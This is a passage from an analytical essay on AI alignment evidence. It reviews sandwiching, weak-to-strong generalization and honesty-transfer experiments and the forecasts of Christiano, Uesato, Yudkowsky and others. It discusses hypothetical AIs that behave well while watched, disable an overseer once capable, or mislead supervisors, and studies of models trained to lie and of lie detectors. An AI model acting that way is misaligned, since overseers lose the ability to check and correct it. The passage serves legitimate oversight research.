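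His complaint follows from conservation of expected evidence, although the two shifts in probability needn't be equally large. In an example with invented numbers, someone assigns a 50% probability to the claim that current methods will fail for superhuman systems. They think a newly released model has a 10% chance of causing an alarming incident if the claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false. An incident would raise their probability to 83%, while a release without one would lower it only to 48%.

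The small reductions still add up. Ten quiet releases would bring the probability down to 30% if each were independent evidence. They would count for much less if all ten were quiet for the same reason, such as the models being too weak to do harm or being able to recognize tests. A theorist who learns nothing from a long run of successes needs an explanation of this kind.

Carlsmith is also cautious about what failures show. If a model has strange motives, it will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs. But those may not be the inputs that matter, and the behavior may not be an attempt to take power. Optimists and pessimists both have to draw conclusions about later models from today's, and counting incidents isn't enough to support either side's conclusions.

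### Refuting a proposal on paper

Under the worst-case standard, one consistent story of how a proposal could fail is enough to refute it, without an experiment. For example, the simplest way of training a reporter fails this standard because it could produce a reporter that tells people what they would believe. Laboratory successes can't establish that a method has no plausible way to fail, because it could still fail in cases nobody has tried. A laboratory failure, however, can reveal a counterexample that nobody had thought of.

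In a 2022 reply to Soares's criticism, Christiano described how ARC searches for counterexamples. The researchers write down a specific way an AI's abilities could carry over to unfamiliar situations. The AI might have a causal model of the world that stays accurate there, reason through long chains of deduction from true premises, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. The researchers then ask whether the proposed alignment method would keep up. If it wouldn't, they add the gap to their list of problems and concentrate on the gaps that known techniques seem least able to close.

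Christiano found the sharp left turn too vague to serve as a counterexample. He wanted Soares to say what the AI would be computing and why a reporter would lose track of it. He compared the situation to one in which a cryptographer is trying to stop attackers from intercepting messages, and a skeptic objects that security is hard and that the real danger is attacks nobody has thought of.

Another participant replied that describing the problem concretely may be the hardest part, and that researchers who work only on failures they can describe will miss unknown ones. That risk is real, but the objection that "something unforeseen will break it" applies equally to every proposal, so it doesn't help researchers choose between them.

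The worst-case standard therefore makes proposals easy to refute, but it includes no criterion for refuting the pessimist. Soares partly supplies one. He offers to go through a list of training techniques that others consider promising, and to change his mind if one surprises him. He would also consider it an enormous advance to build an AI that predictably filled the universe with diamond and kept to that goal after its abilities began to generalize widely. He chose diamond because it is much easier to define than truth. His offer concerns techniques and the reasons they might work, so someone could take him up on it without running an experiment.

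### Results that would still be informative

Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to successes. A method that fails against models too weak to be dangerous has failed under favorable conditions. So a theorist who accepts all four steps should still want the experiment run, mainly because the method might fail.

Some experiments would test the argument's own assumptions. Christiano described one to Alfour, though he offered it as a demonstration that would alarm AI companies. An AI can gain reward by cheating, but an overseer corrects it whenever it does. A sufficiently capable AI could disable the overseer instead. The result would be alarming if the AI behaved well until it was capable enough, then disabled the overseer without any earlier failed attempts at cheating. This would support the claim that good behavior in weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave.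 If the AI made clumsy attempts first, researchers would have some reason to expect warnings elsewhere. Christiano notes that language models are difficult to use for this experiment because they are trained on a great deal of human writing, and may respond to the level of oversight described there rather than the level in the experiment.

Researchers could also test Yudkowsky's claim about shallow patches by training a model not to seize control in one invented setting and then placing it in settings that look very different. If the model tried to seize control in those settings, his claim would already hold for current models. If it didn't, his claim would lose only a little support, because he made it about superintelligence.

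More generally, Christiano advises choosing methods whose requirements people can check in advance. If a method depends on understanding how a model works internally, researchers can check whether they understand how current models work. If it depends on the model's being unable to tell tests from real use, they can measure how well models tell them apart. That measurement would affect how much weight other results deserve, because a model that can't tell whether it is being tested has no reason to behave better in tests, unlike Bob, who knows that the townspeople can still remove him.

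## Sandwiching: what theorists conceded and what was found

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of laboratory evidence, but he accepted one kind of experiment before anyone had run it. In early March 2021 Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which proposed sandwiching. Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), left written comments, and she answered them.

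Cotra's draft said that most MIRI researchers would probably consider such work very unpromising or even harmful. Yudkowsky called this unfair. She then described his position as "cautious relative optimism" compared with his view of other alignment work outside MIRI, and he endorsed the new wording.

### What Yudkowsky accepted

Yudkowsky would have been more hopeful about finding a model's knowledge inside it, but he thought sandwiching might lead to an important question. If an AI is better than people at finding inputs, how can they use it without it finding inputs that fool them?

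He suggested building a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, while it is still too weak to fool people who are harder to fool. The second group could then examine its answers, which would give researchers "a possible check on whether the methodology actually succeeded". He added that the researchers must not try too many times, and that the system must not be too capable, already be an AGI, or anticipate that the harder-to-fool people will check its answers. He ended this list of conditions with "&c", so he didn't consider it complete.

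The limit on attempts prevents researchers from revising a worthless method until the experts approve it by chance. If 20 variants each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The full sandwiching procedure has this problem unless researchers use fresh tasks for the later rounds, because they revise their technique after each expert verdict.

The limit on capability excludes a system that fools both groups, because the experts' approval would then mean nothing. It also restricts the test to systems whose misleading answers someone can still detect. The condition about anticipation excludes a system like Soares's Bob, which might deceive nobody while it expects experts to read its answers, but might behave differently once they have gone.

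Yudkowsky was asking about an AI that searches for inputs people will accept, which adds a requirement he didn't list. An experiment can meet all his listed conditions and still leave his question unanswered if nothing in it pushes the model to convince its overseers.

Cotra expected that techniques that worked in a sandwiching experiment would have a good chance of working beyond it. Yudkowsky replied that people should hedge this claim very carefully. The system in the experiment might be too weak to model human psychology in detail. The researchers might have applied only a little optimization, and the system would not have changed its own environment as a much smarter AI would. He wanted researchers who reported a success to list five such conditions that had held in their experiment and might be necessary for the success.

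He gave no probabilities and no threshold for success, so readers can check whether an experiment met his conditions but not how much its result should have changed his mind.

### Hubinger's standard and Cotra's answer

Hubinger wanted models that tell people everything the models know, a property he called ascription universality. The honest reporter in ARC's vault would be an example. He doubted that building useful applications would test for this property. He thought getting good medical advice from GPT-3 would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine, most of it unrelated to honesty. He preferred that researchers work directly on getting GPT-3 to answer truthfully, because they could try many techniques quickly.

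Cotra answered that usefulness was only a check that researchers had chosen a hard enough problem, and she agreed that polishing a product would waste their time. She worried that a call to make GPT-3 honest would lead people to correct errors they could already see. She wanted researchers to work on tasks where the model was better than its supervisors, for example by having people who can't program supervise a model so that it writes better code.

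They also discussed Christiano's work, from which Hubinger had taken his standard. Cotra thought Christiano's worst-case goal was probably impossible, but that something less strict might work in practice. Hubinger agreed that it was probably impossible, but expected researchers to learn a lot by finding out how much of the goal they could achieve.

Before there were any results, Cotra's point about visible errors left Hubinger "more convinced that this is a good idea", though he still feared a lot of useless product engineering. But he named no sandwiching result that would show that a model's answers reflected all its knowledge. Accuracy alone couldn't show this, because a model may have knowledge that no one has managed to elicit.

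A commenter on the published version of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* raised a related worry, that a system might produce things that look good to its supervisors but aren't. In the commenter's example, someone wants a design for a fusion power generator but doesn't understand their needs well enough to ask the right questions. A sandwiching experiment can catch this failure only if the experts know what to ask.

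### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment explicitly based on Cotra's proposal, with the simplifications described earlier. They hired ten people, five for the exam questions and five for the story questions, and had them answer 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. The model was an assistant with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful.

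One participant in each group did far better than the others without help, scoring 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. Both beat the model, so they didn't count as non-experts, and the researchers left them out of the results. The researchers acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the model didn't help. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
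| --- | --- | --- |
| One person without the model | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model at its best, with step-by-step reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model beat the model's best result by about ten points on both tasks, which closed just under 40% of the gap to the expert estimate on the stories and just over 40% on the exams. They were also overconfident. When the weighted vote produced the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories. Some participants accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew little about the subject and had few ways to check.

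Bowman and colleagues also wrote that if non-experts in a full research program succeeded on the first attempt, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models, this would suggest that the techniques were likely to work on broadly superhuman systems, "at least in some important ways". If no strategy of a given type was good enough, they said, researchers should find out how often such strategies failed and how harmful the failures were. They gave no probabilities for these outcomes.

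Their own experiment aimed only to show that suitable tasks existed and that talking to the model helped. They considered both points established, but wrote that their results did not justify using simple conversation to oversee more capable systems.

### Why people and the model did better together

Participants may have needed little skill at judging the model to achieve the gain. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the 2022 data and finds that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they had talked to the model for more than one turn. Its researchers suspect that people simply answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise believed the model.

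A rough calculation shows that this strategy could have been enough. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, the average without help. If they instead take the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

which is what participants with the model actually scored. The match is partly luck. People don't know exactly which answers they know, and the model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard. The pattern in the data also has another possible explanation, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. But these results can't show that participants were good at telling when the model was wrong. If the strategy does explain the gain, the advantage will disappear once models know everything their overseers know.

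The story questions need a different explanation, because the model had the whole story while the participants had only five minutes. A researcher who worked on the reanalysis later described a transcript in which a participant asked the model for the passage behind its answer, read it, and saw that the passage supported a different answer. This is closer to real oversight, but it worked because the participant understood the passage better than a 2022 model did.

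### Later studies

*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments with preregistered predictions. In one, 192 people each answered four questions, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. Its direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. The researchers chose topics on which participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't.

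The researchers predicted that people with the model would be more accurate than the model alone. Instead, these people scored 71%, which was much better than before they talked to the model but below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Conversation moved them toward the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's answer would have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

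Half the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall. It did seem to help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The other experiment used 106 freelancers who had passed a trial task. Each answered 48 questions and could spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. They all saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and half also saw its suggestions about what to look up. Those with suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten people without AI help also averaged 73%.

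In both main groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, after their research. But experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help, so this is weak evidence against research assistance in general. The study is stronger evidence that time, money and a search engine don't reliably overcome the influence of the model's first answer.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* used much newer models and had more success on a different kind of task. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote requirements for 37 websites. In the researchers' method, a model breaks the task into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, and the user can answer "don't know". The score is the share of the intended requirements that appear in the final document.

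| | No interaction | Free conversation | Small decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The researchers' headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini and compares small decisions with free conversation, which made Gemini's documents worse than no interaction did. Compared with no interaction, the gain from small decisions was 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and about 4% for Claude.

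Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated most of the "users" and had the full list of intended requirements in its instructions. This was a useful test of whether a model can find out what someone wants when that person already knows. But in the oversight problem that worries Yudkowsky, the model has the crucial information, and people have to tell whether it is misleading them.

### How far the studies met Yudkowsky's conditions

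The limit on attempts was easiest to meet in *Confirmation bias*, because the researchers fixed their hypotheses and most of their analyses beforehand, though they changed the instructions and payments partway through the experiment with freelancers. Bowman and colleagues tested one simple method, but their participants could try different strategies over 100 questions and see the right answer after each. This seems to have made little difference, since average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* relied mainly on simulated users and an automated judge, which make it easy to repeat attempts, so the limit matters more there.

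Bowman and colleagues and *Confirmation bias* both used answer keys, so the model couldn't fool the checkers. The website study is less secure against this because its judge was a language model, which might accept text that only appears to meet a requirement. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with other evidence to validate it, and also had people score some finished websites.

Nobody measured whether the models expected to be checked. This matters little for the 2022 assistant and GPT-3.5, but it matters more for the models in the website study if, as S.K. argues, current models can often tell that people are testing them. But none of the studies gave the model a hidden aim that would have given it a reason to behave well for the checkers, so expecting them would probably have changed little.

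That also means the experiments mostly lacked the pressure that Yudkowsky assumes in his question. RLHF had rewarded the 2022 assistant for pleasing raters, but nobody trained it to convince these participants of false answers. The two-sided arguments in *Confirmation bias* come somewhat closer, because one side had to argue for a wrong answer. The website study also used reinforcement learning on users' feedback, which could in principle teach a model to win approval without deserving it, but the users could compare the model's proposals with a list of what they wanted.

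In the two studies that used quiz questions, models fooled the people who were easy to fool, often just by being wrong. Nobody had yet built the system that Yudkowsky described. The methods were deliberately simple, so their failures are only weak evidence against more elaborate methods. But they show that meeting his conditions was easier than passing his test.

The studies didn't meet Hubinger's standard either. Bowman and colleagues say that their method elicits only the answers a model gives when asked directly, and that the model may have a good deal more knowledge than those answers show. A result in *Confirmation bias* hints at this. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate the questioning style of one participant who had particularly long conversations, its accuracy on a set of similar questions rose from 75% to 84.9%. They think the longer exchange gave the model more opportunity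 to correct itself. If so, the model could work out more than its first answers showed.

### The claim that it "worked wonderfully"

In 2025 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, published an essay arguing that alignment is still a hard problem. A forum user replied that each aligned model could oversee a slightly smarter successor, and cited the 2022 experiment as evidence that this step works. The user wrote that sandwiching had "worked wonderfully" because weak humans and AIs with some expertise could supervise a stronger misaligned model.

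Bowman and colleagues ran a different test, in which participants had no older, trusted model to help them, only the model they were overseeing. The researchers did not independently establish that this model was misaligned. They treated the improvement itself as initial evidence of some misalignment, because the model could evidently do better than it did by default. Participants using the model still scored 15 to 17 points below the expert estimates.

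Another user objected that people had helped only because they had skills the model lacked. This user was more impressed that people with the model had done better than people without it, since that meant they had gained knowledge from the model. But if experts had supplied the labels used to train the model, those experts had already done part of the work that the non-experts were supposed to do.

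The first user answered that people's and models' skills would remain complementary. But the user later conceded that a proper test of sandwiching would probably have to wait for superhuman models, or use weak models to oversee somewhat stronger ones.

Hubinger replied that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* stated that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using in production the kind of scalable oversight protocols that researchers test. Companies may use them without saying so publicly, but outsiders can't yet compare the laboratory results with how the protocols perform in production.

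### Whether results carry over between protocols

Even a clear success with one method may be weak evidence about another. Sudhir and colleagues make this criticism of earlier debate experiments, which compare protocols by the judge's accuracy. Accuracy depends on how well each protocol exposes errors, but also on how much information it gives the judge and how honest the model happens to be.

The criticism applies to sandwiching too. On the exam questions in 2022, participants who conversed freely with the model scored 18 points higher than they would have by accepting its direct answers. In the larger conversation experiment of *Confirmation bias*, participants scored 4 points lower than they would have by doing so. The protocol was much the same, but the experiments differed in how much the model knew and how much the participants could add, so neither figure measures how well conversation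 works as oversight.

Sudhir and colleagues ran a small trial of their alternative, which measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth, on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and some of the models arguing to it had a calculator, which it lacked. Models gained the most from arguing for the truth in debate. Consultancy did worse than leaving the judge to decide alone. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that letting the judge question the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

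This is a warning for sandwiching by conversation, although people may be harder to manipulate than a small language model. To apply the same measure to sandwiching, researchers would have to instruct the assistant to defend wrong answers as well as right ones, which would add some of the pressure missing from the 2022 study. But Sudhir and colleagues concede that their measure works only if current models can imitate misaligned behavior reasonably well.

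## Weak-to-strong generalization: odds stated in 2021 and later results

In the sandwiching experiments, people questioned a model until they were satisfied with its answers. Weak-to-strong generalization relies on training instead. Overseers supervise the model as well as they can and hope that it will do better than their supervision, or behave equally well where they can't check it. Christiano proposed a test of the second hope in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. He gave odds on a good result and said how good and bad results should change people's views, so his post contains one of the clearest cruxes about oversight.

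### The French experiment

A language model such as GPT-3 learns French, including a good deal about what the sentences mean, by predicting the next word in French texts. It can also write English, so it should be able to answer English questions about French sentences. Christiano compares it to a future AI that has learned, by making predictions, things that no human knows and that people want to ask it about.

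He sorts the questions into grammar, the literal meanings of words, and tone, such as whether a speaker seems angry or sad. The overseers in his example can look up grammar in a textbook and words in a dictionary, but they have no way to check tone. They train the model to answer the first two kinds of question accurately and then ask it about tone. The real experimenters have bilingual speakers, who supply answers on grammar and meaning during training and judge the answers about tone only at the end.

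| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | yes | yes | yes |
| Training rewards plausible answers | yes | yes | yes |
| Training rewards accurate answers | yes | yes | no |

The top row distinguishes this experiment from an ordinary test of whether a model can handle unfamiliar material. The model already uses tone when it predicts French text, so a wrong answer would be hard to blame on missing information. The experiment tests whether the model's tendency to report information it has extends to a new kind of information.

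Models usually generalize better from a thousand categories, but Christiano prefers three to five because he thinks the real problem has only a few big steps. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On a third kind they make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and on a fourth they never get the right answer. Overseers could train a model on the first three kinds and would have to rely on generalization for the fourth. He also suggests other divisions, such as training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or training on texts for schoolchildren and testing on texts for college students.

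Christiano's main addition is the middle row of the table. An overseer who knows no French can still tell that "*en colère* means angry" doesn't answer a question about whether the author is angry or sad. The overseer can therefore reward answers of the right kind without knowing whether they are correct. For stricter checks, the overseer could compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning of the sentence, or ask about the same expression in several contexts and penalize contradictions. A model that passes all these checks is either answering truthfully or making up very convincing nonsense. Since it has to answer truthfully about grammar and definitions anyway, Christiano hopes that answering truthfully about everything will be the easiest policy for it to learn.

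His biggest worry was that French is too easy a test. Text on the internet contains many honest answers to questions about French and very few convincing false ones, so honesty may be easier for a model to learn here than on subjects that no human understands. He therefore suggested moving to games, with a model that plays Go or StarCraft and explains what is happening. A commenter on the post proposed an artificial version with no human text. A model would learn to estimate the shortest distance between two points in a network. Researchers would then train it to report distances to points along the way, but only in small networks, and check whether its reports stay accurate in large ones.

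### Two forecasts

Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not by itself produce accurate answers in the third, and he thought adding plausibility training made success much more likely. His estimate of about 50% for a strong positive result therefore probably applies to the experiment with plausibility training. He didn't say how accurate the answers about tone would have to be.

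He thought that finding convincing falsehoods should trouble optimists and that finding real transfer should make pessimists "lighten up". He also expected the first result to persuade some machine learning researchers, and the second to suggest quantities researchers could keep measuring on later models for early signs of trouble.

In a forum comment collected in *All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*, Uesato put the chance of a negative result above 80%, though he called this a very rough number. He expected the model to do well enough on tone to impress many people, but to give plausible wrong answers more often than a model that people had supervised on tone directly.

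If Christiano and Uesato had been forecasting exactly the same outcome, success would have been at least 2.5 times as likely under Christiano's forecast as under Uesato's (50% against at most 20%), and failure at least 1.6 times as likely under Uesato's as under Christiano's. An observer who had trusted both equally would have been about 62% confident in Uesato's forecast after a failure, or 71% confident in Christiano's after a success, so one experiment would not have settled which of them understood generalization better.

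Uesato distinguished two reasons for optimism. The first is that a model trained on questions people can check might also be honest on the rest. The second is that people might be able to check nearly everything that matters if AI systems summarize arguments and break up hard questions for them. He called the second one optimism about scalable oversight, in the narrow sense that excludes weak-to-strong training. He suggested that a negative result would count against the first reason but not the second, and Christiano replied that this seemed right.

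The same failure would therefore have been a bigger setback for Christiano than for Uesato, who already expected it and placed his hopes in the second approach. Christiano also mostly thinks about the second approach, but he considers it inadequate in some cases and is looking for methods that keep working however capable models become. For that, he needs some kind of honesty to generalize.

A success would also have meant less to Uesato, who was substantially more pessimistic about questions on the internal signals that neural networks pass to one another than about questions on French. People have intuitions about how French works even if they can't speak it, so they can invent consistency checks. Inventing checks for a network's internal signals would be much harder. Christiano said he was about equally optimistic about both kinds of question.

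Christiano and Uesato disagreed most about plausibility training. Christiano thought each added check would rule out more of the bad ways to answer, until only a few ways remained and telling the truth might be the easiest to learn. Uesato expected a whole range to remain, from complete honesty to answers that are coherent but often wrong. He gave plausibility training less than a 1% chance of working without any transfer from the other categories, citing earlier experiments in which models learned to satisfy careless raters. Christiano objected that those raters hadn't checked for coherence, for example by asking several questions about the same text. Uesato agreed that nobody had really tried, but still counted the failure of half-hearted attempts as evidence.

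### A difference of seven points

Another commenter asked Christiano what he would conclude from the result they considered most likely. Researchers would train one copy of the model to give correct answers about tone and another only to give coherent ones. Both copies would give incoherent answers 10% of the time. The first would also give coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and the second would do so 17% of the time.

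The first copy is right 80% of the time and the second 73%. Reaching about nine tenths of the first copy's accuracy looks like good transfer, since the second had no correct answers about tone to learn from. But the second copy also gives 70% more answers that sound right but are wrong, which oversight is supposed to prevent. The commenter added that the difference may have little to do with honesty, because correct answers also teach the first copy more about tone and what people mean by "tone".

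Christiano said he would "tentatively" call this a negative result. He thought coherence training could largely convey what people mean by tone, so he didn't think a misunderstanding of the term explained the whole difference. But he wanted to know how close stricter coherence checks would bring the second copy to the first one's accuracy, and whether the difference would shrink in larger models. He also wanted to look at individual questions on which coherence training had turned nonsense into a convincing error.

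The performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the model was right 40% of the time before any of this training, coherence training closed 33 points of a 40-point gap, a PGR of 0.83. If it was right 70% of the time, coherence training closed 3 points of a 10-point gap, a PGR of 0.3. A forecaster who had defined success as closing at least half the gap would report a success in the first case and a failure in the second, although the two trained copies had the same scores in both.

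Results of this kind also tend to fall where the two sides' expectations overlap. Suppose an optimist expects a difference of 0 to 10 points and a pessimist expects one of 5 to 15, with every value in each range equally likely. A difference of 2 or 12 points would settle the matter between them. A difference of 7 is equally likely on both views, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and neither should change their mind. The test also needs enough questions to measure the difference. If each copy answers 100 separate questions, a seven-point difference could easily be chance, and it takes about 400 questions each to make that unlikely.

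Christiano conceded in the same discussion that the differences would probably be small compared with the effect of using a bigger model. He hoped to find at least one setting where transfer came very close to direct training, or kept getting closer as models grew.

### What Burns and colleagues found in 2023

In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, small models labeled every kind of question that the large models faced, but their labels were often wrong. In Christiano's design, by contrast, the overseers are right about what they check and don't assess the accuracy of the rest.

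Burns and colleagues tested models of many sizes, from roughly the level of GPT-2 to GPT-4, on three groups of tasks. The table gives the PGR when they simply trained the large model on the small model's labels.

| Task | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 22 language classification tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students, but about 25% when the teacher was the smallest model |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were similar in size |
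| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, rarely above 20% |

The researchers did much better on the language tasks when they added a training term that rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answer, even where the small model's label disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess, they got some improvement by training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. No method worked well on all three groups of tasks.

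The poor result on ChatGPT answers matters most in practice, because developers use models that predict human preferences to train their assistants. A pessimist can fairly point out that the method did worst on the task where researchers would most like weak supervision to work. But Burns and colleagues tried only simple methods, and adding one term to the training loss had greatly improved results on the language tasks.

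The results on Christiano's question about larger models were also mixed. Larger students generally recovered more of the gap on the language tasks, but on chess, a larger student with the same teacher recovered less. Extrapolating these two trends to superhuman models would lead to opposite conclusions.

Burns and colleagues named pretraining leakage and the imitation of human errors as the main differences between their experiments and the real problem. They studied imitation and found that larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This is somewhat encouraging, but the teachers in these experiments were small models rather than humans.

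The confidence term, which helps when the large model's most confident answer is the true one, has a related weakness. If the model is most confident about what its overseers would believe, the term would strengthen that tendency, and the training labels would not show which case applied.

Another objection comes from Burns and colleagues' finding that, for the largest models, putting a handful of examples in the prompt was competitive with training. This means the large models already had much of the ability the tasks required and needed little more than a hint about which task it was. The method is meant to draw out what a model already knows, so the finding doesn't refute it, but it does make success on the language tasks less surprising. It also leaves open whether a hint would be enough for knowledge that no human has written down.

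Some later work examines when to use weak labels at all. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to recognize the questions a strong model can answer, and uses the strong model's own answers as labels for those. The method beat the alternatives the researchers tested. But it assumes that the strong model's answers are honest, which is what an overseer of a possibly deceptive model most needs to establish.

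### Honesty on questions that training left out

In 2023 Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Generalization Analogies*, a benchmark that is closer to Christiano's design. They trained reward models, which score answers for use in training other models, on one kind of question and tested them on another. They wanted to know whether training on easy questions, such as what the capital of Germany is, would lead to truthful answers on questions that people can't check, such as whether a piece of alignment research is any good. They tested 69 pairings of training and test questions, and the benchmark consists of the 15 hardest.

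Neither honesty nor instruction-following carried over by default. The reward models tended to favor answers that resembled text from the internet. For example, models that had learned to judge ordinary requests, such as one for a healthy grocery list, did poorly on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Methods that used the models' internal representations did better than ordinary training but also failed often.

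These models had learned to prefer familiar-sounding text, the kind of mundane failure Christiano expected from such systems. As far as anyone could see, they had not learned to tell overseers what the overseers wanted to hear. The benchmark also did not include plausibility training, and Christiano had guessed that the version without it would fail.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly dealt with models that lie or conceal things, rather than models that haven't learned to report what they know. In November 2025 Anthropic compared ways of making deliberately dishonest models tell the truth. Combining training on general examples of not deceiving people with prompts asking for honesty worked best. More complicated methods, such as reading the truth from a model's internal state, did worse.

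The same researchers also tested lie detection. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5. A simple detector averaged 0.82, and the best one, which asked an honesty-trained model to classify the answers, averaged 0.88. Anthropic cautions that the models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies consistently in other situations, including when they served as the lie detector themselves. A model that had also learned to do so would presumably be harder to catch.

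Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues got a worse result in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026). They trained detectors on lies that open-source models had produced, then tested them on kinds of lie not covered in training. The trained detectors barely beat models that had only been prompted, and larger prompted models often beat the trained detectors. Detection generally improved with model size, though not at every step.

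Training models to report their own misbehavior has been more successful. In one set of experiments, it raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training. A researcher who reviewed several such studies concluded that the effect carries over only if the training includes situations in which the model would otherwise have been dishonest. This complicates oversight, because people have to find such situations and know the truth in them. For Christiano's experiment, this conclusion suggests that training a model on accurate answers about grammar would teach it little honesty about tone if it had never been inclined to mislead people about grammar.

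Nobody understands very well why such training carries over. One successful version shows a model a wrong answer, presented as its own, and trains it to admit the mistake. When researchers used the model's own errors instead, the model stayed more reliable on facts. But its honesty carried over much less to tests in which it was under pressure to conceal something or had a hidden objective to disclose. The researchers found little conclusive evidence for any explanation.

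In another experiment, researchers trained some models to give final answers that matched their reasoning and others to give answers that contradicted it. They then asked both groups questions unrelated to the training, about subjects that the Chinese state censors. Both groups changed in the same way. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited honesty training for a change that dishonesty training also produces. The French experiment would need a similar control, such as a copy of the model trained on false answers about grammar and definitions.

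### How the forecasts did

None of these results settles either forecast. Burns and colleagues gave their models flawed labels for the tested task, and Clymer and colleagues left out plausibility training. The later honesty studies mostly used models with an incentive to mislead, whereas Christiano proposed starting with a model that had never learned to answer a certain kind of question. His experiment would have needed open-ended answers from the model, overseers who didn't know French, and a category that only the bilingual judges could check.

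Uesato's expectations described what happened more accurately. He expected substantial transfer that would impress people, with some remaining errors that direct supervision would have avoided. The 2023 results on language tasks fit this well, and so does the rise in honest answers from 27% to 52%, which still left almost half the answers dishonest. But part of his confidence came from comparing transfer with direct supervision, a standard that almost any indirect method misses by some margin.

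Christiano's 50% forecast is harder to judge, since a single result can't show that it was wrong. The judgment also depends on what counts as success. He told Uesato that a method meant to work without limit would need answers that reflect everything the model knows, and no result from 2023 to 2026 comes near that. But he had also written that success on the translation task would be "surprising and cool", which is a much lower standard. A PGR of nearly 80% on language tasks might have met it, but a PGR of 10% on ChatGPT preferences would not.

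Christiano's statements about what people should conclude from each result haven't really applied either, because they covered clear failure and clear transfer. The experimental results were mixed, and the balance depended on the task and the method. An optimist about generalization should have become less confident after the failures of the reward models and lie detectors, and someone who had expected no transfer at all should have partly revised that view after the results on the language tasks. Neither change follows from Christiano's wording alone, because he didn't say what people should conclude from mixed results.

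### Whether anyone changed their mind

No prominent theorist seems to have published a changed probability in response to these results. Very few had published a probability to begin with, so some may have changed their minds without publishing a revision. Christiano and Uesato recorded numbers for the experiment itself, but neither gave before-and-after estimates of how likely oversight was to work.

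One reader of Christiano's post returned to it with a later result about instruction tuning, the training that makes models follow requests. Instruction tuning had strengthened models' reliance on what words already mean more than their ability to learn new labels from examples. The reader took this as some positive evidence for the optimistic case, and perhaps for the idea that getting models to do what people mean is not too hard. The reader didn't say how strong the evidence was, and the result isn't direct evidence about honesty.

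Another reader noted that much of traditional alignment theory assumes a goal learned in training will generalize to something nobody wanted. In the reader's example, a model rewarded for making people happy might fill the galaxies with smiley faces. The reader thought it would be great news if experiments showed this assumption was badly wrong, and that evidence for it might help persuade AI companies to slow down. This reader would not want to bet the future on goals generalizing correctly, but wanted more data and "not just philosophy".

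Others consider this kind of evidence irrelevant. In a separate discussion of whether bigger models generalize better or worse to unfamiliar material, one participant wrote that neither answer had any clear bearing on alignment. On this view, an AGI will, almost by definition, apply its abilities in new situations better than current systems do. The problem is that its alignment will carry over less well than its abilities, and a study of generalization as a whole can't separate the two.

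The French experiment was designed to separate them, because it tests honesty only on knowledge the model already uses. The participant could still argue that the forces that make abilities and honesty diverge will appear only in much more capable systems. They would then expect the difference to be small in current models, and they could be asked how small it would have to remain, and up to what level of ability, to change their mind.

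## Debate: results that did and did not change minds

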